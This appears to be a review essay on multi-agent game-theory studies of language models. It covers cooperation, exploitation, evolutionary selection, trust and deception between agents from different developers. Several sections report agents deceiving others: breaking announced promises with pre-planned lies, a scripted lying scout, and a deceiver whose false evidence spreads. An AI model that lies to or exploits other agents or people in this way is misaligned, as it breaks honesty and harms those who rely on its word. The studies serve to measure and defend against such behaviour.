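These two numbers give a rough estimate of which strategy would earn an opponent the most. Suppose a model cooperates with probability p after its opponent cooperates and q after its opponent defects. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an opponent that always cooperates in a long game earns 3p a round, one that always defects earns 1 + 4q, and one that alternates earns (1 + 4p + 3q)/2. The table applies these formulas to seven of the models.

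| Model | Cooperates after cooperation (%) | Cooperates after defection (%) | Opponent's points a round if it always cooperates | If it alternates | If it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 2.78 | 2.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 2.51 | 2.18 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 2.02 | 2.12 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 1.52 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
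| Ministral 14B | 48.3 | 24.1 | 1.45 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

An opponent does best by cooperating with Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in the study, and with Gemini 3 Flash. Alternating does slightly better against GPT-4o Mini, and always defecting does best against the other four. Defecting against GPT-5 Nano earns little more than the safe payoff of 1 because that model rarely cooperates.

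The models that lose most to a constant defector are in the middle or lower part of the cooperation ranking. Ministral 14B loses about 0.24 points a round relative to its safe payoff, and Llama 3.3 70B loses about 0.22. Opus 4.6 always cooperates in the first round and loses a point there, then loses about 0.05 a round. That adds up to 1.4 points in a ten-round game, compared with 1 point for tit-for-tat. A buyer who chose Llama 3.3 70B over Opus 4.6 because it cooperates less could end up with an agent that is easier to exploit.

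Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso notes that an opponent could learn to exploit this by defecting, and that the data can't show whether the pattern comes from the model's reasoning or is a by-product of training.

All these rates pool ten different games and every opponent, so the calculation is reliable only if a model reacts to the previous move in the same way in every game and against every opponent. Pooling also undermines one of Affonso's labels. The paper calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, whose behaviour fits a strategy that punishes a single defection forever. But tit-for-tat also never cooperates straight after a defection. The two strategies differ only once the opponent has gone back to cooperating, so they can't be distinguished by a rate based only on the previous round.

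### The last round

In the tenth and last round, when nobody could retaliate, the models split sharply.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
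| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |

Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a self-interested player cooperates until a cooperative reputation no longer benefits it. The wording of the Gemini 3 models' reasoning fits this, referring to trust and reputation through round nine and then to strategy and defection. The models don't divide exactly by developer. Cooperation by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 drops almost as sharply as that of the Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses about half of its cooperation in the last round.

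The 57 per cent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 probably understates how often it cooperates with a cooperative partner. The model cooperated about as often in round ten as in round nine, and it rarely cooperates after a defection, so most of its last-round defections were probably responses to opponents that had already defected. Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not apply backward induction.

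This kind of cooperation, which Affonso describes as robust to exploitation in the endgame, poses little risk to the model's partner in round ten but leaves the model itself open to exploitation. If Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 played each other as they did the scripted opponents and cooperated for nine rounds, Gemini would defect in the tenth. Claude would lose 3 points out of 30, as a tit-for-tat player does against a last-round defector. A single final defection causes the same loss however long the game lasts, so it matters most in short games.

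### One defector among cooperators

Affonso reports the matches between different models as cooperation rates, which show that cooperative models cooperate less against defectors but not who profits. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) is a smaller study that gives a clearer view of single pairings. Four open models played the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds, this time with the options named Cooperate and Defect. The models were Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

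When the models answered without reasoning first, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, both with copies of themselves and with one another, regardless of which company had trained them. Llama-3-8B, the smallest, defected in almost every round, and all six of its pairings with the larger models (three partners, with each model in either seat) ended in mutual defection.

Cooperation collapsed quickly in the pairs with Llama-3-8B. They scored between 0.07 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 (constant mutual defection) to 2 (constant mutual cooperation), which allows for about three cooperative moves by either player in 50 rounds. The larger model therefore lost at most about 3 points relative to its safe payoff of 50. The defector gained perhaps a dozen points from its partner's early moves, but each player would have earned 150 if both had cooperated throughout.

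By the safe-payoff standard, the larger models were barely exploited. They reciprocated, and the main harm was that both sides lost the benefits of cooperation. A company whose agent met Llama-3-8B would still have reason to be unhappy with the result, but a less trusting agent would have earned only about 3 points more. The developer didn't matter here, since Llama-3-8B ended cooperation with the larger Meta model just as it did with the two Qwen models.

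Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then examined the models' internal processing using the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if it stopped after a given layer. For about three quarters of Llama-3-8B's layers, the estimate favours defection. It then swings to a 95 per cent probability of cooperation near the end, before falling to 39 per cent in the final layer. Llama-3-70B has the same late swing but finishes at 82 per cent. The researchers could move Llama-3-8B's probability of cooperating from 0 to 92.5 per cent by fixing one component of its internal state at different values in a single layer.

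The late swing also appears in the models before instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is some evidence against Affonso's view that cooperative dispositions come mainly from the later, developer-specific stages of training. It doesn't refute that view, because the researchers ran their causal tests on only one small model and found that later training adjusts the strength of the effect.

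The wording of the prompt strongly affected cooperation. When the researchers kept the payoffs but renamed the options Circle and Square, cooperation fell from 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent in the three larger models but rose from 2 to 72 per cent in Llama-3-8B. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, none of the three larger models cooperated more than 39 per cent of the time. The result that one small defector ends all cooperation therefore comes from a game that the models had probably seen many times in training, with its usual labels of Cooperate and Defect, which a customer's agent haggling over a warranty claim won't see.

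### Which agents spread when the successful ones are copied

If companies and users switch to the agents that do best, game results affect which agents are in use later. Researchers often simulate this selection with the Moran process, which starts with a population of fixed size, say 12 agents. At each step, one agent is copied, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. Because no new types appear, chance and payoffs eventually leave only one type. Biologists call this fixation, and the probability that a newcomer's type reaches it is its fixation probability.

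A newcomer that is as successful as the residents takes over a population of 12 one time in 12, or about 8 per cent of the time. If it always earned 10 per cent more than the residents, its chance would be only about 13 per cent, because most newcomers disappear by bad luck while they are rare. Researchers therefore have to run simulations many times and compare the newcomer's success rate with its chance of success without selection.

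In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran early evolutionary tournaments, though without a Moran process. They put models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemmas alongside classic strategies and varied the probability that a match would end. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) summarises their results as showing that each developer's models had a recognisable style, and that Google's were aggressive while OpenAI's were cooperative.

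Zúñiga Bolívar followed this with a Moran process study of four Western models, and then, in *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), applied nearly the same method to four Chinese ones. In both studies, each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language instead of choosing moves itself, and another step turns the strategies into programs. The programs play prisoner's dilemmas of 1,000 rounds, and their payoffs determine how a population of 12 agents, which starts with four of each attitude, evolves. The main result is how many of the 500 runs end with only aggressive agents, compared with the third that would do so without selection.

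The table shows that percentage for three ways of asking for the strategies: a direct request in the language of game theory, a request framed as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and a direct request after which the model criticises and rewrites its answer. The last column shows the results for the direct request when eight of the 12 agents in the starting population are aggressive.

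| Model | Direct request | Real-world scenario | Self-revised | Direct, aggressive majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 23 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 12 | 4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 19 | 27 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 1 | 14 | 12 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2 | 18 | 13 | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 8 | 21 | 23 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 13 | 16 | 37 |

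Aggressive strategies did worse than chance in all of these conditions. The reason is clearest with Qwen3-Max, whose aggressive strategies never cooperated and earned about 1 point a round against everyone. Its cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round against each other and 0.999 against the aggressive ones, a loss of one point over 1,000 rounds, just as tit-for-tat would have lost. They retaliated at once, so the aggressive strategies gained almost nothing from them. GLM-5.1's aggressive strategies cooperated about 30 per cent of the time and took over more often, since partly cooperative aggressors are harder to shut out.

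The four Chinese models and the four Western ones both average 5 per cent in the direct condition, and the differences within each group are larger than the difference between the groups. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory, not the region, sets a model's cooperative disposition. This is good evidence against treating Chinese models as one block, but weaker evidence that the laboratory sets the disposition. Rewriting the request as a real-world scenario raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure by 22 points, while no two models differ by more than 13 in the direct condition. The rewriting also changed the ranking, with DeepSeek V4 Pro having the highest figure of the four Chinese models under a direct request and the lowest under the scenario. Google's two models differ by 12 points in the direct condition, close to the largest gap between models from different companies.

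The statistical tests in the two papers can't settle the question, since each model supplied only one set of 75 strategies per style of request. Five hundred runs show precisely how that set evolves, but not how much a second set from the same model would differ. In the Western study, each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so programming skill could have affected the result. The Chinese study fixed this by using GPT-5.4 Mini for all four, and converting a tenth of the strategies with a different model changed the aggressive share by at most 4 points.

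Accidental moves did more damage than any choice of model. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, all-aggressive outcomes became more common for all eight models under all three styles of request, rising from 1 to 44 per cent for Qwen3-Max. Retaliating at once protects an agent from aggressors, but it also punishes accidental aggression.

Neither study mixed strategies from different developers in one population, so the results show how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its own cooperative ones, not whether one company's agents can take over from another's.

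### Newcomers in a group of Claude agents

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) mixed models from different developers in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Their game has six players, who start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses everything with a probability the experimenters set. An equal share is 20 units per player, and contributing it is worthwhile for the group only if the risk of loss is above 50 per cent.

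The next table shows the results when one newcomer joined five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. Each cell gives the newcomer's average expected payoff, followed by the average for the Claude agents it played with.

| Newcomer | Risk 10% | Risk 50% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.2 / 18.4 | 21.4 / 17.4 | 21.0 / 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.4 / 18.2 | 20.8 / 18.6 | 21.2 / 19.0 |
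| Qwen3-235B | 17.2 / 18.7 | 20.6 / 18.8 | 20.8 / 18.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 14.6 / 19.6 | 14.8 / 18.9 | 14.8 / 18.9 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite out-earned the Claude agents at every level of risk, Qwen3-235B did so at the two higher levels, and Grok 4.20 never did. All players at a table face the same pool and the same risk, so whoever contributes less earns more. The Claude agents tend to contribute slightly more than an equal share, Luna and Flash-Lite slightly less, and Grok far more.

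The Claude agents lost very little to the newcomers. Among themselves they earn about 19 units at each level of risk. They earned 0.3 to 1.4 units less with Luna present, and slightly more with Flash-Lite present at the highest risk. With only ten games per cell, differences this small could be noise.

Whether the Claude agents appear exploited relative to the safe payoff depends on the risk level. An agent that contributes nothing can expect at least 36 units when the risk is 10 per cent, 20 when it is 50 per cent and 4 when it is 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, the Claude agents fall about 17 units short, but this is waste rather than exploitation, because copies of Claude playing together fall equally short and no newcomer comes close to 36 either. At 50 per cent, the Claude agents end up to 2.6 units below the safe payoff while Luna ends above it, which fits the definition of exploitation.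 However, the amount is small, and nearly half of the shortfall also appears when Claude plays only with its own copies.

Grok 4.20 is the better example of an exploited model. When one Luna agent played with five Grok agents at a risk of 50 per cent, Luna earned 29.2 and each Grok agent earned 8.4, well below the 20 that Grok could have secured by contributing nothing. Grok often keeps contributing after the pool is full. With five scripted partners that always contributed the maximum, it contributed another 16 units on average after its contributions could no longer change anything. But copies of Grok earn only 5.9 each when they play together, so the Grok agents did better with a free-riding Luna agent in the group than in self-play.

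Huynh and colleagues then calculated which newcomers would spread. They used a relative of the Moran process in which an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and is likely to copy that agent if it earns more. In their main setting, an agent copies another that earns one unit more about 73 per cent of the time. In a population of six, the size of one table, a newcomer with no advantage would replace five Claude agents one time in six. Luna's probability of replacing them was at least 0.91 at every risk level, Flash-Lite's was at least 0.88, and Grok's was close to zero.

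Qwen3-235B's chance of taking over a Claude population depended on the population's size. At 90 per cent risk, it was 0.56 with six agents and practically zero with 30. Qwen contributes its share for nine rounds and then, in 93 per cent of cases, nothing in the last. A single Qwen agent does not harm a group of Claude agents, because the Claude agents' extra contributions cover the shortfall. As the number of Qwen agents grows, the group misses its target. With one Claude agent and five Qwen agents, only 7 of 30 groups reached it.

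When the whole population plays in one group, that failure hurts everyone equally, and other agents still copy Qwen because it earns slightly more than its neighbours. In a larger population, Claude agents are grouped with each other more often, so they keep reaching the target and earn more on average. The same pattern held when all five models competed. At 90 per cent risk, selection within a single group gave Qwen the largest long-run share, and groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random. With 30 agents, selection favoured Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly an equal share, and groups always reached the target.

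A company that replaces its agents based on which ones did best in each small group could therefore end up with agents that gain at their neighbours' expense and leave everyone poorer. Comparing average earnings across many groups avoids this, at least in this game.

### Why reported cooperation rates disagree

The studies rank developers in conflicting ways. Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Vallinder and Hughes, who tested older models in a giving game, found Claude the most cooperative, then Gemini, then GPT. In Zúñiga Bolívar's own study, GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative Western model, but OpenAI's small models are at the bottom of Affonso's list.

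Some of the disagreement between studies comes from testing different versions, as the Mini line's fall from 50 to 6 per cent shows, but results also differ for the same version. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 per cent of its moves in Affonso's games, less than half as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet the two models had nearly identical results in Zúñiga Bolívar's direct condition. Affonso asked models for moves, while Zúñiga Bolívar asked for whole strategies with a prescribed attitude. The second study therefore measured how well a model writes a cooperative or aggressive plan on request, rather than whether it chooses to cooperate unprompted.

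The length of the game also matters. A model in a one-off game has no future cooperation to protect, and CoopEval found widespread free-riding before players had any history with each other. Anthropic's frontier models, by contrast, cooperated in every first round of Affonso's ten-round games. These results are compatible, but results from repeated games are weak evidence of how an agent will treat a stranger it expects to meet once.

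Reasoning before answering can change whether a model cooperates. Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round against a copy of itself when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked it for only an answer, but almost never when they asked it to think step by step first. Affonso compared models with and without a thinking mode and found no consistent effect on cooperation across developers.

The goal stated in the prompt can also affect how much an agent contributes. Huynh and colleagues included a condition with no risk of loss, where a contribution helps nobody. Under a neutrally worded prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed 18 of its 40 units, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 20. When the prompt added that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered, these contributions fell to 0.3 and 1.4, while Grok 4.20 still contributed about 37. The added sentence hardly changed Claude's and Flash-Lite's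 contributions when there was any risk of loss, even at 10 per cent, where contributing nothing would have earned more.

Lack of understanding doesn't seem to be the cause. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Flash-Lite and Luna usually identified which plan had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk while their contributions did not. Asking a model what it should do can therefore give a different result from observing its play. The goal condition is the closest to actual use because real agents act under instructions from a principal, but Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of it and only in self-play. Affonso planned to vary goals and cover stories but did not run those conditions at scale.

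GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are the newest models in these studies, and they appear only in the collective-risk game. When the five models were told to care about their own payoffs, only Luna contributed little when the risk was low and a full share when it was high. GPT-5.4's results don't establish whether Luna would also retaliate against a defector or defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

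## Experiments on what agents believe about one another

Agents cannot lie in games where they only make moves. In a negotiation or a shared project, however, an agent usually hears what the others say they intend or know before it acts, and it may also learn which model they run on. It can lose by believing too much or too little of this.

### Plans, announcements and actions

The bill-splitting game in which a lone Llama agent earned 0.02 a round comes from an experiment on promises. Shi and colleagues divided each of the ten rounds into three stages. Each agent first wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their intended actions in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, every agent saw all the announcements and chose its action in private. The announcements were not binding, and the researchers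 prompted each agent to maximise its own payoff.

After each round, the agents learned what everyone had announced, done and earned. Each agent then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the other agent reliably follows through. It saw these scores again when it planned the next round.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in six games. Three were the bill-splitting, crowded-bar and public goods games. The others were a fishing game, in which the lake collapses if the total catch is too large; a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone suffers unless at least one player gives up a small gain; and a weakest-link game, in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. In some groups, all agents used the same model. In others, one newcomer joined four agents of another model and announced either first or last, or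 two newcomers joined three. The researchers ran each combination 20 times.

The private plans help distinguish planned lies from changes of mind. When GPT-5.2 agents split the bill with copies of themselves, they broke 97 per cent of their announcements, and their plans had nearly always described the lie beforehand. The plan is also text that the model generates, so it may not describe how the model reached its decision. Honesty depended heavily on the game. Claude agents playing with copies of themselves never broke an announcement in the weakest-link game but broke 62 per cent of them in the volunteer's dilemma.

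### Who lost in the bill-splitting game

Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment and adds $1.20 to everyone's share of the bill, including their own. If everyone orders the cheap dish, they get 3.00 each. If everyone orders the expensive one, they get 2.00 each, which is also the safe payoff.

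Shi and colleagues don't report how often each model ordered each dish in mixed groups, but these rates can be calculated from the rules. Two diners in the same round pay the same share, so their payoffs differ by 5 if they ordered different dishes and are equal if they ordered the same one. An average gap of 2.60 therefore means that the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish more often than the Claude agents did, by 52 percentage points. Each expensive order also lowers the group's total payoff by 1, so the payoff gap and the group total together give the rates in the last column.

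| Group | Llama's payoff | Others' payoff | Payoff gap | Llama's loss against self-play | Llama's loss against safe payoff | Llama's cheap orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Llama agents | 2.99 | – | – | – | −0.99 | 99 |
| One Llama, four Claude, Llama announces first | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.97 | 1.98 | 52 |
| One Llama, four Claude, Llama announces last | −0.10 | 2.67 | 2.77 | 3.09 | 2.10 | 56 |
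| One Llama, four GPT, Llama announces first | 0.82 | 2.37 | 1.55 | 2.17 | 1.18 | 31 |
| One Llama, four GPT, Llama announces last | 0.23 | 2.68 | 2.45 | 2.76 | 1.77 | 58 |
| Four Llama, one Claude, Claude announces first | 1.95 | 5.99 | 4.04 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 92 |
| Four Llama, one GPT, GPT announces last | 1.82 | 6.31 | 4.49 | 1.17 | 0.18 | 90 |

The payoff gap is largest in the last row, where a single GPT agent earned 6.31 at the expense of four Llama agents. Yet each Llama agent finished only 0.18 below its safe payoff, because one free-rider costs each of the others $1.20 and they still gain from one another's cheap orders. The lone Llama agent among Claude agents faced a smaller gap but finished 1.98 a round below its safe payoff. A company would therefore pick the wrong group if it used the payoff gap to decide where its agent most needed protection.

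Claude and GPT agents earned 2.00 each in every mixture of the two. Measured against the safe payoff, neither model exploited the other, though both earned 1.00 less than they would have if every agent had ordered the cheap dish. With one GPT agent among four Claude agents, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. Within a few rounds they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust in each other rose. The trust scores measured whether agents kept their word, so two agents that honestly announced they would defect could score each other highly.

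Surprisingly, the appendix also reports that in groups of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents finish 2.85 ahead. Several other figures for groups with two newcomers appear to have the newcomers and the majority swapped, so these groups are weak evidence either way.

### Did the Llama agent believe what it heard?

Shi and colleagues argue that Llama loses because it treats announcements as commitments, and so orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while Claude and GPT treat announcements as cheap talk.

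Llama's self-play casts doubt on the idea that agents cooperate only when they believe one another's promises to do so. Five Llama agents broke 98 per cent of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Each agent therefore heard four others say that they would order the expensive dish, and cooperated anyway. The agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07, close to the lowest possible.

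The last column of the table rules out the simple alternative that Llama orders the cheap dish whatever happens. Llama ordered it 99 per cent of the time in self-play, about 90 per cent with one defector in the group, and between 31 and 58 per cent with four, so something about the other agents' behaviour or words changed its choice.

The appendix data can partly separate the words from the behaviour. Shi and colleagues report how often the majority agents broke their announcements and how often Llama's order matched a majority agent's announcement. Claude and GPT agents ordered the expensive dish in practically every round when Llama announced first, so every broken announcement must have been a false promise to order cheaply. Combining these figures with Llama's rate of cheap orders gives the following estimates.

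| Majority (Llama announces first) | Majority announcements that falsely promised the cheap dish (%) | Llama's cheap orders after such a promise (%) | Llama's cheap orders after a truthful "expensive" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT agents | 79 | 39 | About 0 |
| Four Claude agents | 14 | 75 | 48 |

The GPT agents mostly lied, and nearly all of Llama's orders of the cheap dish came after a false promise. That fits the explanation, although Llama disregarded most false promises. The Claude agents mostly told the truth, and Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time after a Claude agent correctly said it would order the expensive one. About four fifths of Llama's cheap orders in the Claude groups followed such a warning.

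Llama therefore lost more to the agents that were honest about defecting than to the ones that lied. Credulity probably explains some of its losses among GPT agents, but among Claude agents the main cause seems to be a tendency to cooperate regardless of what the others say. This remains uncertain because the data do not show which rounds the false promises came in. Claude's false promises may have come mostly in the first round, when Llama had not yet seen anyone's order and might have cooperated anyway. A version of the game with no announcements would test this directly, since an agent that cooperates out of habit would lose about as much as before.

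The researchers also argue that extra information hurts an agent that trusts it, citing Llama's larger losses when it announced last. Those losses were larger by 0.12 a round among Claude agents and 0.59 among GPT agents, so something about the sequence may matter. But every agent saw all the announcements before it ordered, so announcing last didn't give Llama any more information when it ordered, only when it announced.

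### Games in which the gap shrinks

A gap between models appears when one agent's cooperative move directly pays another agent. Gaps were small in the weakest-link game, at 0.38 or less, because an agent that makes less effort lowers the reward for everyone, including itself. They were also small in the public goods game, at 0.45 or less, and somewhat larger in the volunteer's dilemma, at up to 0.62.

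Shi and colleagues list the bar game among those with minimal gaps, but their own appendix reports a very large one. A lone Claude agent among four Llama agents finished 7.36 or 8.51 ahead, depending on when it announced. The Llama agents almost always stayed at home, for a payoff of 0, and the Claude agent went to an empty bar, for a payoff of 10. The Llama agents lost nothing, since they earn about 0 among themselves and 0 is also their safe payoff. Similarly, in the fishing game, GPT and Claude newcomers took between 0.76 and 1.85 more per round than the Llama agents did, but the Llama agents earned about 2 each, the same as without the newcomers.

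### How far a promise is worth believing

A companion experiment suggests that believing promises is a poor policy with most models. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from six developers the same six games as single rounds and asked what each model would do after every possible combination of announcements. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6 per cent of cases. In the games with only two actions, they did so in more than 70 per cent of the cases where they could gain by it. Their reasoning usually did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. However, the experimenters chose the announcements, so the models might still keep promises they make themselves.

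Talk can also help cooperative agents. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each. In self-play groups, average cooperation across six models rose from 59 per cent without talk to 92 per cent when the agents could post messages that everyone saw. Claude Sonnet 4.5's contributions doubled from 10 tokens to the full 20. Messages that only one recipient could see helped much less, raising the average to 70 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with private messages than with none.

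The exception was Alibaba's Qwen Plus. It contributed nothing when it played silently against copies of itself, and when it could send public messages, it promised contributions and broke a third of the promises. But when one Qwen agent joined four Claude agents, with messages allowed and no way to punish it, 99.5 per cent of all moves were cooperative, so Qwen must have contributed something in nearly every round. In groups that contained both Qwen and xAI's Grok 3, which also tends to free-ride, cooperation had weakened by the last rounds. A cooperative majority seems able to sustain cooperation with one unreliable agent but not two. However, Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a Qwen agent that put in one token while the others put in 20 would count as cooperating.

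### Catching a lying scout

Besides announcing what they will do, agents tell one another facts, and an agent that judges promises well may still believe a false claim. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's own models. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of the situation, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

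Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One averaged all the scouts' reports, including the liar's, and the other dropped a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Accuracy in the routing task fell as the dishonest scout lied more often, but much more for some models than for others. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally did better across several kinds of task.

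The models in this test all came from one developer, so a company can't tell how easily an agent will fall for a lie just from knowing that it is a Claude model. The test also doesn't show how models from other developers would behave. The liar in the test is fairly easy to catch because it lies at a constant rate about things that others can also see. A seller's agent that told the truth for nine rounds and lied once, about something only it knew, would leave no contradictions to find.

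### Ignoring the one agent that knows

Believing other agents too little can be as harmful as believing them too much. In a "hidden profile" task, a group must choose between options, and the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong one. The facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives strict rules for building such tasks. The shared facts plus any one private fact must still point to the wrong answer, so that no member can solve the task alone. All the private facts together must point clearly to the right answer, and removing any one of them must make that answer impossible to establish, so that every member's contribution is needed.

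Anthropic had groups of four copies of the same model discuss and then vote on choices of this kind, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the right option in about 85 per cent of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than guessing between the two options. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Human groups fail in the same way, by talking mostly about what everyone already knows.

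Some of this happens because the group doesn't believe the member with the decisive fact, and some because that member never mentions the fact or drops it once the others seem to agree. The vote alone does not distinguish these causes, which call for different remedies. An agent that keeps quiet needs to learn how useful its information is to the others, while a group that ignores the fact needs to take a lone dissenter more seriously.

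*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) combines the two problems by placing a liar in a group whose members each hold some of the facts. When all the agents were honest, they could pool what they knew and recover the truth. A single deceiver that held a key piece of evidence did great damage, because the others adopted its false evidence and kept repeating it after the deceiver had left. Adding members who had no evidence of their own made the group less likely to settle on the false answer, but moved it towards uncertainty rather than towards the right answer. The study recommends that agents track who saw something first-hand and who merely repeated it, so that they don't count repetitions of one lie as independent evidence.

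### Suspicion and openness

A rule such as "discount the source that disagrees with the rest" would catch the lying scout, but in a hidden-profile task it would lead the group to ignore the one member who has the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that no single trust setting can fix both failures, because lowering trust to reduce credulity makes agents more likely to ignore accurate information.

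An agent needs to tell valid corrections from manipulation. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a real signal from noise, offers a way to measure this ability. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) applies the theory to agents whose users dispute an answer, some with a valid correction and some with a manipulation, such as citing a source the agent can't check. The method measures how readily an agent concedes overall separately from how much more readily it concedes to valid corrections than to manipulation.

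*Correction or Manipulation?* uses the word "vigilance" for an agent's ability to tell valid corrections from manipulation, and distinguishes it from distrust. Suppose one agent concedes to 80 per cent of valid corrections and 60 per cent of manipulations, while a more suspicious one concedes to 40 and 20 per cent. The usual measure of discrimination converts each agent's two rates to positions on the normal curve and subtracts the second from the first, which gives 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 for the first agent and −0.25 − (−0.84) = 0.59 for the second. The second agent gives in to manipulation a third as often, but it is no better at telling the two apart, and it rejects most valid corrections.

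In groups of agents from different developers, an agent trained to be less trusting will lose less to lying co-players, but it will also turn down honest offers and ignore true warnings. Researchers can tell whether training has made an agent more discerning or just more suspicious only by testing it with both honest and dishonest partners. This is hard to test in bargaining, since a seller's claim about a rival bidder may be true.

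People solve the problem with the help of courts and reputation as well as by judging character. Anthropic notes that courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and that people who lie risk their reputations. An agent that meets a stranger's agent for the first time usually has no record of its past conduct and no court to appeal to. But it may know which model the other agent runs on, and this also affects how it behaves.

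### What model labels do to a group

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a repeated public goods game and told them either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. This difference significantly changed how much the models cooperated.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of labels in larger, mixed groups. Each group had a shared goal and 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models. In one game the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75 per cent of the votes. In another they voted to remove members one at a time until only a few were left. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it with a short message to two peers of its choice. No agent gained by favouring its own family.

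The researchers then varied only the labels. Some groups saw each agent's true model family, some saw shuffled and therefore false labels, and some saw none. To find out whether a group had split, the researchers used an algorithm to cluster the agents by which ones followed one another's votes, then scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Labels shown | Match in leader election | Match in removal game |
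|---|---|---|
| None (compared with true families) | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled families | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

All 24 sets of groups with true or shuffled labels split along the labels, and none of the 12 sets without labels split. When the labels were shuffled, the clusters followed the false labels much more closely than they followed the models' real families. The groups split again when the researchers replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, so the effect doesn't depend on what the models have learned about one another's reputations. Without labels, agents from the same developer did not noticeably side with each other.

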